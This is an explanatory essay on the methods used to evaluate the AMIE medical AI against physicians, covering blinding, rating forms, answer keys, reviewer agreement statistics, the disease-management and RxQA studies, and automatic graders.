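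Even when the order of consultations is random, an interviewer who asks unusually good questions may teach the actor which facts matter, and the actor may then volunteer them to the next interviewer. If AMIE asks more questions than the physicians do, physicians who follow AMIE gain more than AMIE does when it follows them. To check for this, researchers can compare only the first consultation in each case. That leaves half the data in a two-arm study and a third in a three-arm one, but a result very different from that of the full comparison would be a warning that earlier consultations influenced later ones.

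### Hiding who did the interview

Opinions about AI can affect both how actors behave and how reviewers rate, in directions that are hard to predict. The video study cites research by Reis and colleagues in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot instead of a physician. An actor who recognised AMIE might do the same, which would count against AMIE. A reviewer might distrust a plan that seems to come from a machine, or be impressed by it.

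An agent's style can reveal its identity even when its name is withheld. AMIE's long, tidy replies may have done this in the first study. In the video study, the voice sounded synthetic, and processing pauses sometimes made actors wonder whether the connection had failed. The researchers call that study only partially blinded.

Even perfect blinding would not stop long replies from earning higher scores for empathy. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that longer replies also helped AMIE in their study, where AMIE kept expressing sympathy while the clinicians wrote short replies.

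A higher empathy score for longer messages is deserved if patients feel better cared for when they receive them, but misleading if patients find them tedious or miss an instruction to go to hospital in the fourth paragraph. Researchers could test the effect of length by having AMIE keep its messages to the physicians' typical length in half of the consultations. If its empathy scores fell to the physicians' level, length would explain its lead, although shorter messages might also leave out useful explanations.

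In the video study, conversations with AMIE and with the physicians lasted about equally long, and the actors' empathy ratings did not differ significantly (76% for AMIE, 69% for the physicians). The reviewers, who had the recordings and transcripts, still rated AMIE's empathy significantly higher (82% against 71%). Length therefore can't fully explain the reviewers' preference, but the actors' strong preference for AMIE in the first study may have depended partly on the conversations being in text.

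### Testing the blinding

The Boston researchers did more than the earlier AMIE studies to hide the source of each output from reviewers. They cut the longer list of diagnoses for each patient to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the clinician's. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both management plans in the same template, with headings for tests, treatment and follow-up, and the study team checked 270 of the resulting texts to make sure the meaning had not changed. They then tested the blinding by asking the reviewers to guess which output came from AMIE.

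The reviewers guessed correctly in 59% of cases (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). This looks close to the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers describe their blinding as robust, but the reviewers made a guess in only 84% of cases.

| | Share of the 98 cases | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed correctly | 59% | 42% |
| Guessed wrongly | 25% | 42% |
| Made no guess | 16% | 16% |

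When reviewers guessed, they were right about 70% of the time (59 ÷ 84). The whole confidence interval lies above 42%, the rate expected by chance. The blinding hid the source from many reviewers, but not all.

Reviewers can guess correctly even when the disguise works, however. They found AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians', and a reviewer who saw a long list of expensive tests might have concluded that no busy doctor had written it. That clue comes from the quality of the plan, which reviewers are supposed to judge, so researchers should not try to hide it. Asking reviewers to explain each guess would help researchers tell whether it was based on style or substance.

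Researchers can also measure the bias directly by showing reviewers the same plans with the labels "AI" and "physician" assigned at random, then telling them afterwards that the labels were random. If a plan averaged 4.2 out of 5 with the physician label and 3.9 with the AI label, the label alone would account for the 0.3-point difference. A 0.2-point lead in the main study would then be weak evidence of better plans if many reviewers had guessed the source.

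### What the remedies remove

Each way of hiding the source also hides something that a clinic might want to know.

Cutting lists of diagnoses to equal length removes an obvious clue to who wrote them and prevents a list from scoring higher just because it is longer, but it can also remove the most important diagnosis. If a physician lists reflux, gallstones and an ulcer, and AMIE lists the same three followed by a heart attack, the shortened lists look identical. In Boston, AMIE's full lists contained the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, while its first three entries contained it for 75%. Shortening the lists can also make AMIE look better than it is, because reviewers don't see unlikely diseases further down that could frighten the patient or lead to needless tests. Reviewers could rate the shortened lists first and the full ones afterwards.

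A common template removes differences in tone, layout and length, but it may also remove the reasons for a recommendation and the emphasis on what is urgent. "Go to the emergency department now, and don't drive yourself" might become "Follow-up: emergency department", which is much weaker advice. The rewriting model might also make a doctor's hurried notes clearer, or bring both plans closer to AMIE's style, since it and AMIE both ran on Gemini 2.5. In Boston, the clinicians' plans came from their entries in the medical record, so the plans already lacked anything the clinicians told the patient but did not write down.

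Asking reviewers to guess whether a consultation was conducted by a physician or the agent does not weaken the blinding, as long as the question comes last. If it comes before the ratings, reviewers may start to look for signs of a machine.

Actors talk to the system live, so researchers can't blind them by editing the conversation afterwards. Researchers have to change the consultation itself, by delaying AMIE's messages, turning off the physicians' cameras or making everybody type. Delaying the messages hides AMIE's speed, an advantage that patients would notice. One actor in the video study complained of frustrating waits between messages when texting with human doctors, and praised the AI for its quick replies.

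A study can avoid part of this trade-off by using two groups of reviewers. One group rates the diagnoses and plans in a common template, where style has little influence. The other rates the original conversations for clarity, empathy and how the advice comes across, though some of these reviewers will recognise the system. If AMIE leads only in the original conversations, its advantage is in presentation, and a clinic using it only to prepare notes for a doctor would gain little from that.

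## Writing the rating forms and answer keys

Reviewers and actors score a consultation by filling in a form, so whoever writes the form decides which qualities count and how often each is counted. The answer key determines which diagnoses and plans count as right. Changing either document can alter a study's main result even if the conversations stay the same.

### What the borrowed forms were made for

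The first AMIE study used 58 rating axes, 32 for specialists and 26 for actors. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the researchers took most of them from three existing sources.

| Source | Original purpose | Use in the AMIE study |
|---|---|---|
| PACES marksheets (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills), from the UK Royal Colleges of Physicians | Marking doctors in a practical examination | Items became five-point scales |
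| Patient questionnaire of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors | Collecting patients' feedback when a doctor's fitness to practise comes up for review | Actors filled it in unchanged |
| A published summary of best practice in patient-centred communication | Summarising research on what a medical interview should achieve | Its six functions became five-point scales |

The six functions are building a relationship, gathering information, providing information, making decisions, helping patients manage their illness and treatment, and responding to emotions. The researchers thought patients could judge only relationship-building, so they split that function into separate questions for the actors to answer, such as whether the doctor showed interest in the patient as a person.

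Because AMIE's developers borrowed rating scales that people already use to judge doctors, they could not invent a test to suit AMIE. But some items fit their new purpose poorly. On the PACES scale for patient welfare, a 5 means the doctor "treats patient respectfully, and ensures comfort, safety and dignity", while a 1 means the doctor causes discomfort and "jeopardises patient safety". A courteous consultation that ends in dangerous advice fits neither description, so two careful reviewers could give it very different scores.

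The researchers added a form on diagnosis and management. A plan can include the right treatment and a harmful one, so the form has separate items for recommending what is appropriate and avoiding what is not. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, extended this form for a study with repeat visits. Three of their added items show the style:

- whether there is a "clinically-significant ERROR in any part of the management plan" that could cause harm (yes or no)
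- "Where a TREATMENT is recommended, are the DETAILS given sufficiently PRECISE?" (yes, no or does not apply)
- whether anything in the plan conflicts with a clinical guideline (yes and justified, yes and unjustified, or no)

The item about harm is the most useful of these for a clinic, but a yes-or-no answer gives a slightly high painkiller dose the same score as sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Asking reviewers to describe each error and rate the worst likely outcome would take little extra time.

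### How many findings are in "30 of 32"?

AMIE scored significantly higher than the physicians on 30 of the 32 axes that the specialists rated. Grouping the axes by the skill they measure makes this result easier to interpret.

| What the axes rate | Number of axes | AMIE significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 6 | 6 |
| Explaining things to the patient | 6 | 6 |
| Relationship, emotions, concerns and shared decisions | 8 | 8 |
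| Diagnosis and clinical judgement | 4 | 4 |
| Tests, treatment and follow-up | 6 | 6 |
| Escalation | 1 | 0 |
| Confabulation | 1 | 0 |

Twenty of the 32 axes are about the conversation. Explanation counts six times, because PACES splits it into five items and the communication summary adds another, while escalation counts only once. If the researchers had split escalation into six items and rated explanation once, the headline result from the same consultations might have been 25 out of 32.

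The 20 conversation axes also overlap, and the formula for repeated diagnoses gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the evidence they provide. If every pair of axes had a correlation of 0.5, a value invented for this example, the average of all 20 would carry about as much information as 1.9 unrelated axes (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5)).

The actors' ratings suggest that the real correlations between axes are substantial. AMIE led on 25 of their 26 axes when everybody typed, but on only two in the later video study. The video study was smaller and used a different version of AMIE, so the change of medium may not fully explain the drop. Still, 23 advantages would be unlikely to disappear together if the axes were independent.

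Researchers can name one or two main rating axes before the study starts and publish the correlations between the rest. For a study about safety, the main axes should be escalation and harmful errors.

### Training towards the form

AMIE's self-play training rewarded some qualities rated on the form, such as empathy, and the researchers also used the form to check whether the training worked. They had AMIE grade 1,142 practice conversations on four PACES axes before and after one round of criticism, and the revised conversations scored higher on all four. Specialists and actors later rated AMIE and the physicians on the same axes.

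The overlap was closer in the disease-management study. That version of AMIE has a component that writes management plans. The developers chose its design by having Gemini 1.5 Pro compare its plans with reference plans on nine qualities. Under the instructions printed in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Gemini judged which plan followed guidelines more closely and which was more detailed, for instance in naming a drug and its dosage. On the specialists' form, a plan also scores higher for following guidelines and, under precision, for giving a drug's name, dose and frequency.

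Training a system to be empathetic or precise is fine if patients and doctors want that, but it makes the system hard to compare fairly with physicians who had no such preparation. A system tuned to a rating form may also be weaker on qualities the form leaves out, and this can't be seen in the scores. Evaluators could show the physicians the form and an example of a good answer beforehand, and keep a few rating axes secret from the developers until the study is over.

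### General scales and case checklists

Most AMIE axes are general scales that apply to any patient. For example, a reviewer might rate history-taking from 1 to 5. The video study instead used checklists specific to each case.

A checklist makes it harder for a pleasant manner to raise every score, because the doctor either asked about weight loss or didn't. It also shows what went wrong. But its author has to decide in advance what a good consultation contains and how much each part is worth. If a checklist for Patricia Wilson's chest pain gave two of its 20 points for sending her to hospital at once, a doctor who did everything else but told her to wait would score 90%. Evaluators can keep a high score from hiding such an error by marking a few items as essential and reporting separately how often each side missed one.

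Checklists also tend to reward thoroughness over judgement. Experienced doctors often need to ask fewer questions than students, so they score fewer points. Brian Hodges and colleagues compared students, residents and family doctors in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999). The family doctors scored worse than the others on checklists but better on general ratings.

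This is a particular concern with AMIE, which can keep asking questions without tiring. One referee of the disease-management study tried the system and wrote in the *Peer Review File* that it asked a lot of questions, like a medical student, instead of the discerning ones that lead to a diagnosis. The researchers replied that blinded specialists and actors had preferred AMIE's conversations, but conceded that it may sometimes be thorough in the way a trainee is.

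Checklists and general ratings fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both and read the transcripts where they disagree. If a consultation scores 18 out of 20 on the checklist but gets a general rating of 2 out of 5, either the checklist is missing something important or the reviewer disliked the doctor's style.

### What the answer key fixes in place

An answer key gives the three reviewers a common standard for rating a list and saves them from having to solve the case. Without it, each might have a different diagnosis in mind. But the key also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, because reviewers who have all read that the diagnosis is angina will tend to agree on angina. If the author of the case made a mistake, as with the heavy drinker whose key gives non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, all three may repeat it.

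Answer keys are harder to write for plans than for diagnoses. Palepu and colleagues note that two physicians with the same patient and information may choose different plans because of their circumstances. They add in their supplement that the guidelines attached to each case are only one valid set, so a system that finds other useful guidelines looks less accurate than it is.

The answer key may also be worse than the answers graded against it. In the developers' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred AMIE's plans to the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time on average. The researchers attributed this partly to automatic graders' known bias toward machine-written text. Some of the reference plans may also have lacked detail.

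A better key for a plan would divide possible actions into essential, acceptable and harmful, and a second doctor would write their own key before seeing the first. Reviewers should also be able to overrule the key and explain why. If they overrule it in 12 of 100 cases, someone should recheck those 12 before calculating accuracy.

### What counts as a match

Even with a perfect answer key, someone must decide how close a diagnosis has to be to count as correct. The table shows 100 invented cases, rated on five levels of closeness like those in the first AMIE study.

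| Least close answer accepted | System correct | Physicians correct | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Very close | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Closely related | 79% | 72% | 7 points |
| Somewhat related | 90% | 89% | 1 point |

The answers are the same in every row. A developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy or a 14-point lead, but the two figures come from different rules. Similarly, AMIE's lead in the first study was statistically significant for exact matches but not under the loosest rule.

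The instructions for an automatic grader need the same care. In the first study, the grader had to answer yes or no to whether a diagnosis was correct. Its instructions allowed a "more specific/detailed" diagnosis but didn't cover a less specific one. For Wilson, AMIE wrote "unstable angina" and the physician wrote "acute coronary syndrome", a broader term that includes it. A grader that followed the instructions literally could accept AMIE's answer and reject the physician's, although both would lead to the same urgent tests.

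For safety, the best rule is to count a diagnosis as a match if it would lead to the same immediate action as the correct diagnosis. Tension headache and giant cell arteritis both cause head pain, but only giant cell arteritis needs urgent treatment to save the patient's sight. If researchers can't agree on which rule to use, they should report accuracy under each one.

### The disease-management study

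People with asthma or heart failure still need care after diagnosis. Palepu and colleagues tested whether AMIE could manage such patients over three visits, and *Nature* published the study in June 2026. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) presented the study as a step from single diagnostic conversations to long-term care.

This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two parts. One talked to the patient. The other searched 627 clinical guidelines, read about six in full, drafted four plans and merged them into one with references. A full round took about 80 seconds, so it ran in the background during the conversation. AMIE wrote its final plan after the conversation ended.

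The 100 cases covered 50 conditions in five specialties, with two cases for each condition. In one case of each pair, the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses, or both. Each case came with a reference plan for every visit and two relevant guidelines, one from NICE, which issues national guidance for health care in England, and one from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians.

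Twenty-one actors each played their cases with AMIE and with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. The physicians had a median of nine years' experience. All consultations were by text chat. The visits were usually about two days apart, although the script might call for a gap of several weeks. The physicians could consult the same guidelines, with no time limit after the chat, and could reread the earlier conversations.

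Thirty specialists rated the plans, with three assigned to each case. The table gives the share of plans rated favourably, AMIE first and physicians second, from the corrected results in the *Peer Review File*.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| No significant error that could cause harm | 96% v 90% | 96% v 91% | 98% v 89% |
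| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% v 78% | 93% v 75% | 97% v 79% |
| Inappropriate tests avoided | 91% v 82% | 91% v 86% | 88% v 90% |
| No unjustified conflict with a guideline | 88% v 81% | 86% v 82% | 85% v 83% |

The specialists rated AMIE and the physicians on 15 axes at each of three visits, for a total of 45 comparisons. AMIE was significantly ahead in 26 and the physicians in none. Sixteen of the 26 concern precision or the use of guidelines, which the developers had tuned AMIE's plans for. The other ten include some of the most important results, such as whether the plan was appropriate overall. AMIE's lead in avoiding harmful errors was significant only at the third visit.

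The largest gap was in precision, and it probably overstates the difference in a clinic. The physicians typed their plans as free text, but Palepu and colleagues point out that doctors normally place orders through software that fills in standard doses. Such software would improve the physicians' precision more than AMIE's, since AMIE already scored at least 95%.

The specialists and actors also rated management reasoning on a new form with up to ten scales, covering skills such as weighing several reasonable options and adjusting the plan over time. In the preprint, the typical result was a tie in 50% of cases, a preference for AMIE in 42% and a preference for the physician in 8%. A referee objected that nobody outside the project had validated the form. The researchers agreed and describe the form as a pilot.

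### What the referees found

In the preprint, one specialist rated each case. After a referee asked about agreement between raters, the researchers collected two more ratings per case. With the added ratings, AMIE's lead on the overall plan at the first visit grew from 14 points to 23, but its significant lead in choosing applicable guidelines disappeared.

Another referee noticed an implausible P value. It was below 0.001, although 100% of AMIE's follow-up advice was appropriate compared with 98% of the physicians'. Only two cases differed, both in AMIE's favor. If AMIE and the physicians were equally good, two differing cases would favor the same side half the time, so the P value should have been 0.5. The researchers traced the mistake to software that mishandled tables with an empty row, and corrected the five affected tests.

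The objections to the physicians' performance are harder to settle. The researchers shared two complete cases. In one, about rheumatoid arthritis, the referee and other doctors who saw the transcript thought the physician had reached a conclusion without asking enough questions. The researchers replied that they had picked the examples to show strengths and weaknesses, and that physicians vary in real life too. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the other 98 had the same problem. The researchers eventually agreed to release all the scenarios, including 20 they had used only for development.

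The same referee found an error in AMIE's written reasoning, where it had planned to give a patient with depression an irrelevant warning about symptoms of heart attack and stroke. The warning did not reach the final plan, and the specialists rated only conversations and completed forms. Nobody knows how often such errors occur, because checking would have meant reading more than 1,200 lengthy records.

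The third referee asked whether AMIE's medical training and two-part design accounted for the results. The researchers reran the cases with a language model as the patient and an automatic grader. The table compares three underlying models in the same two-part design.

| Share of visits rated favourably | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same model with AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without AMIE's training |
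|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about family history | 84.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Appropriate plan | 79.0% | 72.3% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate escalation | 94.0% | 89.7% | 98.3% |

AMIE's training improved its history-taking but worsened its plans and escalation advice, whose scores fell in all four designs the researchers tried. With a rating form that covered only communication, the training would have looked successful.

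The newer general-purpose model beat the trained one in every row of the table. It may have had an unfair advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patient and graded the results. The researchers now say that some of AMIE's special design may become unnecessary as general models improve.

### The RxQA medication test

Palepu and colleagues also created RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, half based on American drug labels and half on the British National Formulary. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions. The researchers kept those it could answer only when given the drug information, and pharmacists then revised the wording and chose the correct answers. Three PCPs in each country took the test.

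| | Without drug information | With drug information |
|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 43.8% | 57.0% |
| AMIE | 51.7% | 65.3% |

Guessing would score 25%. AMIE's lead was significant on the questions pharmacists rated as harder, but not on the easier ones. AMIE also had to find the right drug information itself, while the physicians received it with each question.

A referee, Cheng-Kuang Wu, asked whether questions written by Gemini would favour a system built on Gemini. Later results suggest that any advantage is small. On the American half of the questions, with access to drug information, GPT-5 and a newer version of AMIE both scored 76.3%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76.5%.

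Those similar scores may reflect a problem with the answer key. Three strong systems all missed nearly a quarter of the questions even with the relevant information available. Before the pharmacists revised the questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash had answered all of them correctly with the label, but it scored 69.0% on the finished American half and 57.9% on the British half. The pharmacists may have corrected its mistakes or made the questions harder. But only one pharmacist revised each question, so some answers may be a matter of opinion. A second pharmacist could check this by answering the questions without seeing the key.

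Another limit is that someone who knows the drug label perfectly could still treat the patient in the sample question badly. The question asks for the right dose of an antihistamine for a woman with a bee sting, widespread swelling and low blood pressure. These are signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction, for which the first treatment is adrenaline, but adrenaline is not among the options.

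### What a guideline captures and misses

Judging a plan against published guidelines lets readers check the judgment in a way they can't check a reviewer's general impression. Expert committees wrote the guidelines before the study began, and anyone can look them up. One referee compared a sample AMIE plan for a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour, with BMJ Best Practice and found that the plan omitted the recommended genetic testing. The researchers added a note about the omission.

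In this study, the case writers based the cases on guidelines, AMIE searched those same guidelines for its plans, and the specialists rated how well each plan followed and cited them. This favours a system built to read and cite documents. The cases were also more likely to fit a guideline than real patients are, because the writers started from one.

The choice of guidelines can also affect scores. NICE writes its guidelines for the United Kingdom, but the physicians worked in Canada and India. An Indian doctor who follows India's national programme when treating tuberculosis may give good care and still lose marks. The researchers acknowledge that the physicians may have been less familiar with the British guidelines, although they had access to them throughout.

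Guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time, so following all of them can be wrong for a patient with several. Palepu and colleagues cite research showing that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. The option to mark a conflict as justified helps if the doctor explains the reason and the reviewer accepts it. Some departures are also not counted because of the cut-off for a favourable rating, since even a treatment with only a "moderate" match counted as in line with guidelines.

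Evaluators could measure judgement as well as compliance by including cases in which the right plan breaks a guideline. An 88-year-old who keeps falling might be better off with a higher blood pressure than the guideline recommends, and a patient who can't afford the preferred drug needs one they will actually take. A system that follows the guideline in those cases should lose points.

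## Using specialist reviewers when the system may be as good as they are

In the AMIE studies, practising physicians had to decide whether a plan that departed from a guideline was a mistake or good judgement, even though AMIE outscored practising physicians on the same cases. If an answer draws on knowledge of a disease that the reviewers lack, they may miss a subtle error in it, or mark it down when it is correct because they would not have given it themselves.

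### Recruiting and matching reviewers

Of the 33 specialists in the first AMIE study, 18 came from India, 12 from North America and three from the United Kingdom. According to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, they had a median of five years' experience after residency, compared with seven for the PCPs they were judging, so their advantage was their field rather than longer practice. A lung specialist knows more than a family doctor about bronchiectasis, but may know less about how many tests a family doctor should order for a cough.

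The later video study used 20 experienced primary care physicians as reviewers instead of specialists. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* explains that they were more suitable peers for judging telemedicine in primary care, and a referee of the first study had made a similar argument. Specialists are probably better at judging whether a difficult diagnosis is right, and generalists at judging whether a plan makes sense in a clinic. A study could have specialists rate the diagnoses and generalists rate the plans.

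Matching reviewers to cases by specialty and region means few people judge each type of case. With three reviewers for each of 159 cases, the 33 specialists averaged about 14 cases each. In a small specialty, two or three strict reviewers could change the result.

The researchers also had to get reviewers to use the rating scales the same way. They wrote instructions with example ratings of a sample conversation, and revised the instructions until clinicians in the United States, India and the United Kingdom gave similar ratings. This removes disagreements about what a 4 out of 5 means, but it can't give reviewers medical knowledge they lack.

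### Combining three opinions

The first study used the median of three ratings, which prevents one unusually harsh or generous reviewer from deciding the score. But if three reviewers rate a plan 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4 even when the reviewer who gave the 2 saw a danger that the others missed.

A majority vote works well for errors that most reviewers notice and badly for subtle ones. The table assumes that three reviewers work independently.

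| Chance that each reviewer notices the error | At least two notice it | At least one notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |

In the second row, the majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer. For questions of safety, it is better to have another physician recheck any consultation that even one reviewer flagged. This takes more work, because if each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound consultations, at least one of the three will flag about 14% of them. Reviewers with similar training may also miss the same errors, in which case a second and third opinion add less than the table suggests.

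Some later studies relied on a single reviewer's judgment of each consultation. In the video study, the same reviewer rated all the consultations for a scenario. This keeps a reviewer's strictness from favouring either side, but there is no second reviewer to catch mistakes. In the guardrailed AMIE study, one reviewer decided whether each conversation contained forbidden medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that another reviewer might have disagreed. While developing the system, they had three people label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations for such advice, and the three agreed 80% of the time.

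### What an agreement figure shows

To show that its reviewers were consistent, the first AMIE study reports a statistic called Randolph's kappa for each of the 32 axes. The researchers first reduced each reviewer's ratings of a case to one yes-or-no question: did this reviewer rate AMIE at least as highly as the PCP? They then measured how often reviewers gave the same answer, using this formula, in which *q* is the number of possible answers:

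Randolph's kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*q*) ÷ (1 − 1/*q*)

The term 1/*q* is the agreement expected if reviewers chose at random and every answer was equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0.5.

Here are invented answers from two reviewers on 100 cases.

| | Reviewer B says yes | Reviewer B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A says yes | 90 | 5 |
| Reviewer A says no | 5 | 0 |

They agree in 90 cases, so Randolph's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

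Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often each reviewer says yes. Each says yes in 95 of the 100 cases, so by chance they would agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of cases. Their observed agreement is 90%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement differently. Randolph's kappa is high because the two reviewers usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa is low because they never agree on which cases AMIE handled worse than the physician. Each reviewer picked five such cases, with no overlap.

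The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* says the researchers chose Randolph's kappa because "no" was a rare answer on several axes. They considered it more suitable than measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for how often each answer occurs. This is reasonable because such measures can be very low even when reviewers rarely disagree. But the rare cases in which AMIE did worse matter most for safety, and Randolph's kappa is little help in judging whether reviewers could identify them.

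The reported kappa values run from 0.51, for asking about medication, to 0.91, for how comprehensively AMIE or the physician explained things. Escalation has the second-lowest value, 0.64. For a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers agreed about 82% of the time. All three agreed in about 73% of cases, and one dissented in the rest. These percentages are rough because the researchers averaged kappas calculated separately for each specialty and location.

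The yes-or-no question also hides some large disagreements, because a tie counts as a yes. If one reviewer thinks AMIE and the physician both gave safe escalation advice, and another thinks both gave dangerous advice, this measure counts the two reviewers as agreeing. A kappa of 0.64 therefore doesn't show how far reviewers agreed that AMIE's advice was safe.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts behind the statistic and the agreement on each answer separately. In the invented example, agreement on "yes" is 95% (180 of the 190 yes answers match) and agreement on "no" is zero. They could also publish the same counts for the original question of whether AMIE's advice was appropriate.

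### How often physicians disagree about a model's answer

The largest set of physicians' opinions on this comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote for judging a model's reply. An automatic grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked the grader by having physicians make the same decisions.

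Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. In about 77% of all decisions, the physician judged that the reply met the criterion. From these figures, a calculation like Randolph's gives a kappa of about 0.55, and one like Cohen's gives about 0.36.

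Physicians disagreed most often about whether a model had asked for the information it needed (30.0% of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). They disagreed least often about whether it had expressed uncertainty properly (19.2%). Physicians in both HealthBench and the first AMIE study therefore found it relatively hard to agree about urgent care, which matters most for safety.

Replacing a few unusual physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians who differed most from the rest, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the criteria also mattered little, and most of the disagreement depended on the particular case.

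Missing information was one of the few causes the analysis could identify. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. When a fact is missing, each physician may fill the gap with a different assumption. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their study, where the overseeing physicians and the reviewers may have imagined different clinics. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling reviewers which tests are available and how soon the patient could be seen in person. Doing so is unlikely to remove most disagreements, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

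Physicians may also disagree with themselves. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how often this happens. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and gave the same reading only 53% of the time. An AMIE-style study could measure this with little extra work by giving each reviewer a tenth of their cases again a month later.

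HealthBench judges single replies, whereas AMIE's reviewers judged entire consultations and had an answer key. The 22.5% figure may not apply to them.

### Whether physicians can find and fix the errors

The overseeing physicians in the guardrailed AMIE study had a harder task than the reviewers, because they corrected the system's work without an answer key. Their edits made 13 of AMIE's 60 diagnoses worse and improved four. They improved 12 of the diagnoses written by primary care physicians and 10 of those written by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

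AMIE's diagnoses were more often right before review, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more chances to make a correct diagnosis worse. Vedadi and colleagues mention this kind of effect as a possible explanation. Any reviewer of a very good system would face the same problem, because when nearly all the answers are correct, a reviewer who changes many of them will mostly make them worse.

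The overseers were much better at correcting confabulations. In one case, AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can find an error like that by comparing the note with the transcript. If the note has all the facts but the conclusion is wrong, the physician has to know more about the disease than the system does, or at least reason better about it.

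The overseers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed changes for clinical reasons, but the independent reviewers found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after the edits. Either one group was often mistaken, or they wanted different things from the notes. The reviewers' judgment of the diagnoses deserves more trust because they had the answer key, but it is harder to say who was right about the plans.

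Without an answer key, reviewers also limit how good a system can appear. If a reviewer would diagnose 85% of cases correctly and marks an answer right only when it matches their own, a perfect system would score 85%. A system that was right 95% of the time would score about 81% if its errors were independent of the reviewer's. A clinic relying on these scores would conclude that the first system erred in 15% of cases and the second in about 19%, when the true rates were 0% and 5%.

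Researchers can plant errors in consultations to measure how often reviewers miss them. They could insert one harmful error, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, into each of 20 sound consultations and mix these in with the rest. If reviewers find 12 of the 20, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find six genuine errors in the other consultations, the true number is probably closer to ten (6 ÷ 0.60).

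That correction is imprecise because, with 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 7 to 17. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because the person who invents them has to know they are errors. The same test should include some correct but unusual answers, checked by an expert in the relevant disease, to measure how often reviewers reject good advice.

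### How AMIE's automatic graders worked

An automatic grader can assess every consultation in a study without fatigue. The first AMIE study used one to match diagnoses with the answer key, and used AMIE itself to rate conversations on four axes from the British practical examination.

The researchers first gave AMIE example conversations along with the scores people had given them, and AMIE wrote an explanation of each score, listing the good and bad points. They then put five of these examples with their explanations, one for each score from 1 to 5, into AMIE's prompt and asked it to rate a new conversation in the same way. AMIE's ratings matched the specialists' opinions better with this method than when it had only the rating scale, or the examples without explanations.

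To check the grader, the researchers took the pair of conversations for each of the 159 patients and counted how often the grader agreed with the specialists' median rating on whether AMIE was better, the physician was better or they tied. The grader agreed with the median about as often as individual specialists did, even though the comparison slightly favoured the specialists, because each specialist's own rating counted towards the median.

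The researchers also compared the grader with two kinds of random guessing, and it beat both. They would have learned more by comparing it with a grader that always prefers AMIE. In a hypothetical case where specialists preferred AMIE in 70% of pairs, called 20% a tie and preferred the physician in 10%, that grader would be right 70% of the time without reading anything. Random guesses in the same proportions would be right only 54% of the time. The actual percentages may differ, but the specialists did prefer AMIE on nearly every axis.

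### Why agreement with physicians can't show that a grader is better

Developers usually test a grader by measuring how often it agrees with physicians. This can show that a grader is bad, but not that it is better than the physicians. In this invented example, a group of physicians and two graders judge 100 answers as right or wrong.

| | Correct judgements | Agreement with the physicians |
|---|---|---|
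| Physicians | 90 | – |
| Grader that copies the physicians' mistakes | 90 | 100% |
| Grader that makes no mistakes | 100 | 90% |

By this test, the perfect grader looks worse than the copy.

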